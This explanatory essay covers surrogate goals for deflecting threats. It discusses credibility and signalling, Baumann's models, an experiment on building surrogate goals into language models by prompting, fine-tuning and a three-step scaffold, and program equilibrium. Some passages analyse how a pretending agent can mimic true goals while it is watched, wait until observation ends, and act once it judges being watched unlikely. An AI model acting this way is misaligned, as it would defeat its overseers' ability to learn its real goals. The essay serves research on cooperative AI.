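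A small challenge may not reveal whether a state would carry out its threat. Slantchev describes "salami tactics", in which a state advances by steps too small to trigger the response its opponent has threatened. The Soviet Union, for example, might have sent advisers to East Germany, then tanks, then blocked the road to West Berlin. If the United States had let the advisers pass, Moscow would have learned little about how the Americans would respond to an invasion, because a resolved defender and a bluffer could both sensibly have ignored them.

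A state can learn more about an adversary's goals by arranging a situation in which different goals lead to different actions. Slantchev says the American troops in Western Europe were too few to defeat the Red Army but would have forced any Soviet attack to be large. Such an attack would have left no doubt about Soviet intentions. However, this method reveals hostile intentions only when the attack comes. Until then, a state waiting for a better moment looks the same as one that never meant to attack.

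### Conduct under observation

Spence borrows a distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis between signals, which a person can alter, and indices, such as age, which a person can't. Agents can alter most of their conduct. Once an agent knows that others are drawing conclusions from its daily behaviour, that behaviour becomes a signal, and an agent that is only pretending to have the same goals will imitate it whenever it would gain more than it lost by doing so.

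Suppose a pretender loses 1 unit of value each day it acts against its real goals, and gains 30 if it convinces an observer. It will keep pretending if it expects to be watched for 20 days, because it comes out 10 ahead, but not if it expects to be watched for 40. An agent that really has the goal loses nothing by pursuing it, so watching for long enough can distinguish the two. But this works only for goals that affect everyday behaviour, and a pretender that knows when the observation will end can wait until then to change how it acts.

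Watching in secret would avoid the problem if the agent never suspected it. Suppose an agent could gain 5 from an act that would reveal its real goals, but would lose 100 if it were seen. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is watching, its expected loss is 10, so it refrains even when it is alone. It acts only if it puts the chance below 5%. If it would lose only 20 by being seen, that threshold rises to 25%. A secret observer therefore learns less about the things an agent strongly wants to hide, and these usually include whether it would carry out a threat or give in to one.

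## What credibility costs the agent's original goals

Watching an agent works best for goals that shape its ordinary conduct, but a surrogate goal is supposed to leave that conduct alone. Baumann considers this one of the main obstacles to the idea. His argument has three steps:

1. Observers learn an agent's goals largely from what it does.
2. A good surrogate goal doesn't change what the agent does unless somebody makes a threat.
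3. Threateners will therefore believe in the agent's original goal but not in its surrogate goal, and will threaten the original.

If Alice sees a doctor, wears a seat belt and avoids dark alleys, Bob has strong evidence that she wants to live. A death threat works on her whether she values survival in itself or only as a means to other things. She sacrifices none of her goals to gain this credibility, because she would have done these things even if nobody was watching. Her ordinary behavior gives Bob no similar evidence about whether she values platinum spheres.

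### What behaviour can reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sort reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same behaviour. An observer with unlimited data on an agent's behaviour would learn which group its reward belonged to, but not which member of the group it was. Alice's old and new utility functions, U and U + V, are in the same group as long as nothing she does affects whether the sphere exists.

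This ambiguity matters only if the candidate goals imply different answers to the observer's question. A baker who wonders whether Alice will buy bread can ignore her feelings about spheres, because U and U + V imply the same answer. But Bob wants to know whether she would give something up to prevent a sphere, and U and U + V imply opposite answers to that question.

Bob could ask Alice to compare outcomes, which is another kind of data that reward-learning systems use. If she said she would rather lose 20 than see the sphere made, he could rule out U if he trusted her, but she would say the same if she were pretending. He could also watch her somewhere else. If she didn't know he was watching, he would learn more from a week of observing her in a foundry that casts large platinum objects than from a year of observing her in an office.

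So behaviour is good evidence of whether an agent values survival but poor evidence of whether it cares about spheres, as Baumann's argument requires. But his conclusion that threateners won't believe in the surrogate goal is slightly too strong. If adopters and pretenders behave alike, their behaviour doesn't change Bob's estimate. If he is 90% sure that an AI agent has a surrogate goal, because he knows its manufacturer builds one into nearly every product, he will still be 90% sure after years of watching it behave normally.

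Baumann himself says that credibility and non-interference are incompatible only if actions are a main source of evidence about goals. He hopes that developers can build advanced AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. By contrast, CLR's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that others will rarely be able to identify such systems' goals easily, so the systems will have to signal them through actions.

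### How much a surrogate goal interferes

Baumann wants non-interference because an agent that changes its goals will usually do worse at achieving its original ones. He suggests making the sphere even rarer by specifying a temperature or a complicated shape.

Rarity reduces interference but may not remove it. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that somebody who would never threaten Alice's life will threaten to make a sphere, and will make it when she refuses. She can hire a firm for 3 to watch the platinum market and prevent this. Under U + V, where a sphere counts as a loss of 100, the firm saves her an expected 10, so she hires it. The fee of 3 is wasted by her original goals, because a sphere made after a refusal does her no harm.

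Non-interference is therefore a matter of degree. Oesterheld and colleagues have measured side effects of this general kind in language models. Bob can observe the waste, but it is weak evidence because a pretender can hire the same firm for the same 3.

### Goals that switch on only under threat

Baumann's dormant surrogate goal would avoid even this waste, because Alice would mind a sphere only if it resulted from a threat. Suppose a sculptor who is already planning a platinum sphere offers to cast a cube instead for 50. Alice would pay if her surrogate goal were always active, but with a dormant goal she would decline, because the sculptor is offering a trade, not making a threat.

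Making the goal dormant worsens the conflict with credibility. Until she is threatened, Alice behaves exactly as she would under U, even in the foundry, so her behaviour can't distinguish her from an agent that only pretends to have the goal. Bob also has to believe that the mechanism that activates the goal will detect his threat, because Alice will refuse any threat it misses.

In the earlier example, making a sphere cost Bob 20, so he needed to be 83% confident that Alice would treat it as a real loss. If he is 90% sure that she has the dormant goal and 90% sure that it would wake in time, he is only 81% sure of both. That is short of the 83% he needs, so he threatens her life. The mechanism can also fail in the other direction, because a sculptor who knows about it can get his 50 by making his offer sound like extortion.

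In a footnote, Baumann suggests that Alice would have no reason to remove the trigger while she still has her original goals. This seems right before any threat arrives, since the trigger might draw Bob away from threatening her life. But once Bob has committed to a sphere threat, she would serve her original goals better by keeping the new goal inactive and refusing the threat. The trigger therefore has to work without her cooperation, and Bob has to know that it does.

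Dormancy might also allow Alice to adopt the goal of preventing something she would actually like. Suppose she supports a hospital and adopts a dormant dread of anyone giving it money. If Bob threatens to make a large donation and carries out the threat when she refuses his demand, the hospital gets the money. Baumann thinks this scheme could turn the worst outcomes of threats into very good ones, but calls it particularly brittle. If the goal were always active, Alice would obstruct donations she used to welcome. The scheme also makes pretending to have the goal more attractive, because a pretender refuses every such threat and the hospital gets a donation each time Bob carries one out.

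### Whether spending can buy belief

Alice could deliberately let her surrogate goal interfere somewhat with her original goals. Baumann suggests that an agent might spend resources pursuing its surrogate goal to make it credible, and would then have to weigh the benefit against the wasted resources. He doesn't consider whether an agent only pretending to have that goal would spend the same amount. The calculation below uses invented figures to examine this question.

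Suppose Bob demands 30 and threatens a harm that Alice counts as a loss of 60. She gives in half the time, and he carries out the threat whenever she refuses. If he doesn't believe in her surrogate goal, he threatens her life, and by her original goals she loses 45 on average, 15 in payments and 30 in harm. If she is an adopter and he believes her, she loses only the 15 in payments, so his belief is worth 30 to her. If she is a pretender and he believes her, she never pays and is never harmed, so his belief is worth 45 to her.

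Either type can try to convince him by visibly spending money on preventing spheres. This money is wasted as far as Alice's original goals are concerned, whichever type she is.

| Amount spent | Adopter's net gain if Bob is convinced | Pretender's net gain if Bob is convinced | Who would spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 25 | Both |
| 40 | −10 | 5 | Only the pretender |
| 50 | −20 | −5 | Neither |

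A pretender has more to gain than an adopter, so she would spend any amount that an adopter would. If both spend 20, Bob learns nothing and both are 20 poorer. If Alice spends 40, Bob should become more suspicious, because only a pretender could profit from spending that much. The pretender gains 15 more because an adopter hands over 15 when she yields. Other figures would give the same result as long as adopters sometimes hand something over.

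An adopter has no reason to pay to be believed, even though she no longer judges by her original goals. She now thinks a sphere is as bad as death, so she doesn't care which of them Bob threatens. She will spend money on preventing spheres only if she expects it to prevent some. Suppose spheres turned up so often that a prevention programme costing 50 would prevent an expected loss of 55 under U + V. She would pay for it, but a pretender wouldn't, because being believed is worth only 45 to a pretender. Bob could then safely believe her.

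By Alice's original goals, however, she would have spent 50 to gain 30, and would have done better not to adopt the goal. The same is true of any sum large enough to deter someone who is only pretending to have the goal. If Alice could foresee the expense, she would never adopt a surrogate goal that she had to prove in this way. The goal would also have to interfere a great deal with the rest of her life, which the platinum sphere was designed to avoid.

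The argument assumes that the signal is an equal burden on both types. It fails if the burden is 30 or less for an adopter and 45 or more for a pretender. Keeping up the right conduct for years might be such a signal, since a pretender would have to remember to avoid spheres, which an adopter would do out of habit.

A public record of how Alice answered earlier sphere threats would also help. To look like an adopter, a pretender would have to pay as often as one, which would reduce the value of Bob's belief from 45 to 30 and remove any advantage of pretending over adopting. Bob wouldn't need to tell the two apart, because both would pay him equally often. This lasts only while the pretender expects more threats, since she has no reason to pay when she faces the last one.

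The argument also fails if there is some sign that a pretender can't produce, however much it spends. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the blush as an example. If Alice were known to blush whenever she lied, she could convince Bob that she dreaded spheres just by telling him, without spending anything. An artificial agent would have such a sign only if somebody built it in, and Bob would then have to trust the builder.

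### Keeping threats as attractive as before

Even if Bob is fully convinced, the surrogate goal may harm Alice's original goals, because it can change how profitable it is to threaten her. Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible.

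A goal that is friendly to threateners helps them take more from the agent and encourages more of them to try, while a hostile goal gives them a reason to punish the agent for adopting it, to discourage other agents from doing the same. They would aim this punishment at the original goal, because that is all the agent cares about when it decides whether to change. Baumann doesn't think this rules out hostile measures, such as a commitment never to give in. But he suggests that an agent might adopt a surrogate goal first, so that threateners would aim any punishment for later measures at the surrogate.

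If Bob understands Alice's goals correctly, a surrogate goal can't be hostile by itself. He can still threaten her life, and she responds as before, so the surrogate goal only gives him the added option of threatening the sphere. Any hostility would come from an accompanying change, such as making her less willing to give in to death threats.

Neutrality is hard to achieve because different factors determine how attractive each threat is. Death threats are illegal, so threatening to make a sphere may be easier. Better mining could make spheres cheaper, and new industrial uses for platinum could make them more expensive. Costs also vary between threateners. Baumann would therefore prefer a surrogate goal whose vulnerability rises and falls with the original goal's. He also considers a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances. With either approach, the surrogate would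 have to avoid overlapping with the original goal, or a single act could harm both.

CLR says this idea helped inspire a condition in its 2026 agenda called foreknowledge independence. The condition guards against an agent that demands more because it expects the other side to take part in the scheme, whereas neutrality is about how tempting the agent is to threaten. Both are meant to make conflict less harmful without changing who gets what.

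### The price of deflecting threats

When it is known how much Bob loses by carrying out each threat, Alice can come very close to neutrality. In an example from CLR, Bob gets 5 if Alice gives in to either threat. If she refuses, he loses 2 by harming her original goal, or 1.9 by harming her surrogate goal. The surrogate threat is never worse for Bob and is better by 0.1 if Alice refuses, which is enough to give him a reason to choose it.

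But Bob may have less to fear from the police than Alice thinks, for example because he is secretly about to leave the country. In that case, a discount of 0.1 won't keep him from threatening her life. She can allow for this by making the surrogate threat more attractive to him, but then she will lose more in bargaining. Baumann modelled this trade-off in 2019.

The threatener knows what it would get from carrying out each threat, θO for the original goal and θS for the surrogate. These are usually losses, so a higher number means a smaller loss. The threatener picks the surrogate whenever θS is greater than θO, and the target's expected gain is p × T multiplied by the probability that θS is greater than θO.

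To find the cost, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Let k, between 0 and 1, stand for how credible the threat is. If carrying it out costs the threatener C, having no deal is worth −k × T to the target and −k × C to the threatener. The rule then sets the payment at

R = k × (T − C) / 2.

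With T = 100 and k = 1, the target pays 30 when the threat costs 40 to carry out, and 40 when it costs 20. Reducing the cost by 20 therefore brings the threatener 10 more. In general, the target's bargaining loss is k/2 times the amount by which θS exceeds θO, or zero when θS is lower.

Baumann then assumes that θO and θS vary independently among threateners, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θO is 0 and that of θS is μ, which the target controls by making the surrogate threat more or less attractive. The target's gain is the chance of deflection in the next table multiplied by p × T, and its loss is the unscaled bargaining loss multiplied by k/2. The last two columns show this gain and loss for a harm of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and k = 1.

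| Attraction, μ | Chance of deflection | Unscaled bargaining loss | Net benefit if p = 10% | Net benefit if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | −1.0 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.01 | −5.2 | 14.4 |

Each increase in μ deflects fewer additional threats than the last and adds more to the loss. Going from 0 to 1 raises the chance of deflection by 26 percentage points and adds 0.64 to the unscaled loss. Going from 1 to 2 raises the chance by only 16 points and adds another 0.85 to the loss. Even at μ = 0, where the two threats are equally attractive on average, the target loses something because about half of all threateners find the surrogate threat more attractive and can demand more.

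If T is measured in standard deviations of the threatener's costs, the surrogate goal is worth having at μ = 0 when p × T is more than 0.56 × k. Raising μ from 0 to 1 is worthwhile when p × T is more than 1.22 × k, and raising it from 1 to 2 when p × T is more than 2.64 × k. In the table, T is 10 standard deviations, so p × T is 1 when p is 10%, and the target should stop at μ = 0. When p is 30%, p × T is 3, and the target should raise μ to 2.

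The table holds k at 1 while p changes, but both describe how seriously to take the threat, so they would probably change together. If they were always equal, they would cancel out, and the target would only have to compare the harm with the spread of the threatener's costs. A harm of 10 standard deviations would then justify even the step from 2 to 3, which requires 7.8. This fits Baumann's view that a surrogate goal could still be worth adopting when T is large. He also says that for some values no degree of attraction would be worthwhile. In his normal example, a sufficiently unattractive surrogate always brings some net benefit, but this can be so small that any fixed cost of adopting the goal would outweigh it.

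The model probably overstates how much harm a surrogate goal prevents, because it uses the same p for every threatener. Threateners who still target the original goal are those who lose relatively little by harming it, and they are also more likely to carry out their threats. In the normal example at μ = 0, half of refused threats end in real harm without a surrogate goal, if threateners carry them out only when θ is zero or more, as in the basic threat game. With a surrogate goal, half of all threats move to the surrogate, but three quarters of the rest would be carried out if refused. Deflecting half the threats therefore reduces the share that ends in real harm by only a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%.

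Credibility sets the agent's original goals back further if the threatener is unsure how vulnerable the surrogate goal is. Baumann's companion note covers the case where the threatener's estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. Suppose the threatener's utility is again 1 − 1/x, and it again knows the vulnerability of the original goal exactly. If its estimate for the surrogate is typically off by a factor of two, the surrogate's median vulnerability has to be 27% higher than the original's before the threatener will prefer it. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of five, the median has to be more than three and a half times as high.

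Alice might adopt more than one surrogate goal, and her payment would rise each time. CLR points out that the reasoning behind one surrogate goal could lead an agent to adopt another to protect the first, and so on. Each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last. With T = 100 and k = 1, suppose a death threat would cost Bob 40 to carry out, and each new surrogate threat costs him 10 less than the one before. Alice's payment rises from 30 to 35 with the first surrogate goal and reaches 50 with the fourth. The last three do nothing for her original goals, because the platinum sphere was already harmless to them.

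## Surrogate goals tested in language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiment they knew of on surrogate goals. They tried to get language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

CLR calls a policy "concession-equivalent" if the agent gives in equally often to both kinds of threat, and notes that an agent can follow such a policy without broadly changing its preferences. The experiment therefore tested how the models responded to threats, regardless of any preferences they might have.

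### Three versions of each threat

The researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios by imitating examples. Each scenario has a description of the situation and three versions of a threat. People then reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them. In one of the examples GPT-4 imitated, an airline wants Miami's airport to cut its landing fees by $30,000. Cancelling a route would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million.

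| Version | What the airline will do if the airport refuses | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cancel its flights to Fairbanks | Give in as often as it did before |
| Surrogate | Burn $100,000 of its own money | Give in as often as it did to the ordinary threat |
| Irrelevant | Spend $100,000 cutting up pineapples | Refuse |

Under the yielding rule, the airport should pay if it thinks the chance that the airline will cancel the flights is more than about 0.5%. An agent with the surrogate goal should be just as quick to pay when the airline threatens to burn money. The pineapple version is a control for models that give in to any expensive threat, whatever its content. Such a model could respond identically to the first two versions, but it would also pay to save the pineapples.

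In early trials, the models' normal behaviour posed two problems. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement because they would refuse both kinds of threat. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the models' training text. Someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless paid $100 probably has some reason to think the victim would mind.

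To get more varied and sensible behaviour, the researchers gave every model long instructions to always give in to highly effective threats and never to threats that would not harm the user. In one of their examples of a threat to ignore, an agent threatens to waste its own resources on useless actions, which is very close to burning money. A model given both these instructions and a surrogate goal therefore has to let one override the other.

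### Measuring a match

The models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers asked for 20 responses to each threat and counted how often the model gave in. If a model refused to answer, they retried up to 20 times per response, and they dropped the scenario if they still had fewer than 20 responses.

Samples this small can make identical behaviour look different. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to either kind of threat, the rates observed in 20 responses to each will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. The researchers therefore squared the difference between the two rates and subtracted an estimate of the part due to chance. If a model gave in 10 times out of 20 to one threat and 12 times out of 20 to the other, the squared difference would be 0.01 and the correction about 0.026, giving an estimate of about −0.016. A true squared difference cannot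 be negative, but the estimates are correct on average, and the researchers averaged them over all the scenarios.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method was to add a page of instructions to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The instructions explained what a surrogate goal is and said to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money like a threatener spending $1,000 on harming the user. They also included labelled examples of what does and does not count as a threat, such as a burning letter with $1,000 inside, which does not. The researchers tried this prompt with and without "chain of thought", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

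The researchers did not include examples of correct responses to threats to burn money, because how often a model should give in differs between models. If one model gives in to a certain ordinary threat 25% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, each should give in at the same rate when the threat is to burn money. Examples showing the correct rate for the first model would be wrong for the second.

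Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, can reproduce such frequencies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and kept the other 32 for testing. In one variant, they showed the model a threat to burn money and trained it to give the response it had earlier given to the matching ordinary threat. The method worked surprisingly well, even though these responses discussed rumours or cancelled flights and never mentioned burning money. The training also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's answers to them unchanged, and irrelevant threats, which the model learned to refuse.

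Other variants used responses written by GPT-4, a stronger model that gave in at different rates. The researchers discarded surplus responses until the share that gave in matched GPT-3.5's normal rate. GPT-3.5 did better when it learned from its own responses to ordinary threats than from GPT-4's responses to the same threats.

### Detect, translate, respond

The last method leaves the model as it is and puts a procedure around it, which engineers call scaffolding. It has three steps:

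1. One call to the model checks whether somebody is making a coercive threat to burn their own banknotes.
2. If so, a second call rewrites the text so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost. It leaves everything else alone, including any sign that the threatener is bluffing.
3. A third call answers the rewritten text under the usual instructions.

If the first step finds no such threat, the model answers the original text. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting, using the paired threats from 71 scenarios.

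Each call has a separate context containing only the text supplied for that step. The text for the answering step mentions neither burning money nor a surrogate goal, so the model can't dismiss the threat on the grounds that burnt banknotes do the user no harm, and the instruction to ignore wasteful threats doesn't apply. The model responds to an ordinary threat and gives in as often as it normally would, so any mismatch must come from the detection or the rewriting. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether a model could follow the same three steps equally well in a single context, so the case for separate contexts rests on this reasoning alone.

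No part of this system has the goal of preventing money from being burned. The system behaves like an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal because the rewriting hides the difference between the two threats from the part that decides. It also resembles Baumann's dormant surrogate goal, with the detector as the trigger.

### How well the answers matched

Fine-tuning brought the models' responses to burning threats closest to their original responses to ordinary threats. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse on every model.

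Even a small mismatch can change what a threatener does. In the earlier example, Bob demanded 100, Alice gave in half the time, and carrying out a threat cost him 40, so he earned 30 on average. If she gave in to surrogate threats only 47% of the time, he would earn 25.8 from them and would go back to threatening her life. He would switch back to surrogate threats only if carrying one out cost him 32 or less, at least a fifth below the original cost.

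The experiment's average squared error doesn't show whether a model gave in too often or too rarely, or whether its errors were concentrated in a few scenarios. An average of 0.001 could mean that the model was about 3 percentage points off in every scenario, or that it matched perfectly in 99 scenarios and was 32 points off in the hundredth. A threatener who knew which scenario had the large error could exploit it.

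The researchers also checked whether each method changed the responses to ordinary threats. They detected no change with fine-tuning or the three-step method, but the simple prompt altered these responses considerably. This would be a serious fault in a real agent, because it would affect how well the agent protected its user even if nobody ever threatened to burn money. The simple prompt's effect on responses to irrelevant threats also varied by model, while the other two methods generally did well on them.

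### Side effects outside threats

To test for non-interference, the researchers used GPT-4 to create 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn but nobody was making demands. In 950 the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 somebody planned it, often as performance art. The model being tested had to choose between an action that would stop the burning and one that would not. Stopping a fire is sometimes sensible anyway, so the researchers measured how much each method changed the model's choices in either direction.

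| Method | Match on burning threats | Typical change when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Close | 1 to 5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | Poor | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the simple prompt | Closest | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The figure for fine-tuning may be high because all the training examples contained threats, so the model was not trained to respond normally to other fires. The three-step method has an advantage here because it changes the text only when it detects a threat. The researchers recommend this method overall, although it needs at least one extra call to the model for every request.

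They also gave the models standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the capability tests, apparently because it more often refused to answer, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about ambition, deference to authority and similar themes. None of the methods changed the answers much, but this is weak evidence. The researchers kept only the statements that every combination of model and method had answered, which left 197 of about 2,200. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts, only three were about resisting changes of goal, and none were about desire for wealth.

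### How far the results reach

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so they were already old when the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which also had the most trouble with the three-step method. It refused to rewrite so many threats that they obtained valid results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It may have refused to write threats to harm somebody, in which case the missing scenarios were probably the nastier ones. These gaps make it hard to compare the two best methods on the same model.

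The scenarios also made the rewriting fairly easy. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The scenario states, before any threat arrives, how much it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. When ScamCo threatens to burn that sum, it is therefore clear which ordinary threat the translator should substitute. A real agent might have to guess what the threatener would otherwise have done, and a bad guess would make it give in too often or too rarely.

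Some ordinary threats have no close equivalent among threats to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a business facing negative advertisements could respond with positive ones, but it has no similar countermeasure against someone burning money. An ordinary threat may also affect a third party that a burning threat would not. For such cases, they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat instead of comparing the responses one by one.

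The experiment also did not include threateners trying to fool the detector. The researchers prepared versions in which the threat was subtle or aggressive, or in which the threatener argued that burning money should matter to the target, but did not use them in the published results. The low rate of side effects shows that the detector seldom mistook a fire for a threat. It is little evidence of how the detector would handle the sculptor who disguises an offer as extortion to get paid, or an extortionist who words a threat to avoid detection.

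The experiment also included no discount on the surrogate threat, since in every scenario burning money cost the threatener as much as the ordinary threat. The three-step method could probably add one if the translator slightly raised the stated cost of the ordinary threat. An agent told that someone would burn $100 would then respond as if the ordinary threat cost $105.

No replication on newer models appears to have been published by December 2026. CLR has begun related work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as they would have been without the change, however the bargaining would have gone. Surrogate goals are meant to be one example. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans to test whether current models recognise such improvements, reason about them correctly and avoid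 commitments that would rule them out. His early impression is that models are mostly poor at this reasoning, even with a lot of background material. He sets out a workflow and invites collaborators.

These planned tests would check whether a model understands the idea and would choose to use it. The three-step method requires much less, because the model only has to spot a threat and rewrite it. A developer may therefore be able to build a surrogate goal into an agent even if the model reasons poorly about bargaining theory.

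Oesterheld and colleagues wrote every threat in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe that the agent had the surrogate goal. An outsider would learn very little from the agent's reply to a single threat. If an agent that has adopted the surrogate goal gives in half the time, one refusal doesn't distinguish it from an agent that is only pretending, and it would still refuse five threats in a row about 3% of the time. The researchers could collect 20 responses to the same threat because they had access to the model and nothing was at stake. A threatener would need similar access, and some assurance that the system it tested was the one it would face.

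## Letting others inspect the agent

A threatener that could read an agent's program might not need to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour. Game theorists have explored this possibility since the 1980s by modelling players as computer programs that read each other's code before acting.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

One of the earlier games is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2, though both would prefer 4.

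In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program. His solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 4. A player who submits a different program gets at most 2, because the other player's program then defects. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". The players don't need reputations or a contract, but they do need a computer that runs the programs they submitted.

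Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure whatever the others did. Some of these outcomes in the threat game are bad for the target. Suppose both sides know that the threatener would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, so the threat would normally be empty. If the threatener submits a program that carries out the threat unless the target's program yields, the target does best to yield and lose 20. But if the target submits a program that refuses whatever it reads, the threatener does best with a program that does nothing. Both pairs of programs are equilibria. Readable programs can therefore make a threat credible as easily as a promise, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one pair over the other.

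Checking for an exact copy is also fragile, because an extra space in one file would make both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such programs that defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

### Programs that prove things about each other

A better program would judge its opponent by what it does, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

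It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of S existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The proof system can prove this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. They can do this even if they are written in different programming languages.

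FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs below a certain length. They show that two programs that defect unless they find a proof of cooperation will still cooperate if the limit is high enough. When they put this case to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect. By the same logic, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of defection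 will defect, even though they seem friendlier. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how high the limit must be in practice.

Critch and colleagues note that such a program rewards only cooperation that it can verify. An opponent that would cooperate goes unrewarded if its code is too tangled to verify, so its designer has a reason to make the code readable. Software can now do some of this checking. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the theory by computer and settled a match-up that Critch and colleagues had left open. An automated system in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems about how nine such programs play against each other and themselves.

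A program can also run its opponent instead of proving things about it. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The small probability ensures that two such programs eventually stop simulating each other. If it is 1%, a program that always defects gets 6 in one game out of a hundred and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.04, which is still less than it would get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) points out that this approach does not distinguish between programs that behave identically.

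Most agents have only partial access to one another, like the follower in Bagwell's model, which received noisy reports. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs could sustain more cooperation when they could learn more about each other.

### When silence is a bad sign

An agent may also want to prove private facts, such as its strength or its goals. Suppose a neighbour will estimate the strength of a state's army and offer the state that many units of territory. Armies have strengths of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, all equally common, and any state can prove its strength by admitting inspectors.

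If no state admitted inspectors, the neighbour would assume that every army had the average strength, 60, so states at 80 and 100 would gain by proving their strength. Once they do, the remaining states average 40, so those at 60 prove their strength too. The average then falls to 30, so states at 40 do the same. The neighbour can then infer that any state that still refuses inspection is at 20.

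Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each set out the argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. It suggests an easy solution for Alice and Bob. If adopters could prove they had adopted the surrogate goal, Bob could treat anyone who offered no proof as a pretender.

The argument depends on agents wanting others to know their type, but *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) says this is false in many settings, and Alice's may be one of them. If her surrogate goal is easy to threaten, she would rather keep it secret once she has adopted it, so her silence would look the same as a pretender's.

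Unravelling can also stop partway if proof is expensive. Suppose admitting inspectors costs 15. If the neighbour expects only states at 20 to stay silent, a state at 40 will admit inspectors, because being left with 25 is better than being taken for a state at 20. But if the neighbour expects states at 20 and 40 to stay silent, it will offer them 30, and the state at 40 will do better to say nothing. Full and partial unravelling are therefore both equilibria. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs rule out full unravelling only if some type would do worse by paying for proof than by passing for the worst type, which here requires a cost above 20.

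Silence is also weaker evidence against an agent when some agents have no proof to give. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds this for senders who can't prove that they lack evidence. If half the states at each level can't admit inspectors, silent states have an average strength of about 51, so states at 20 and 40 that could admit inspectors can appear stronger by staying silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to senders who may not know the facts themselves. An AI system that can't examine its own goals would be in that position.

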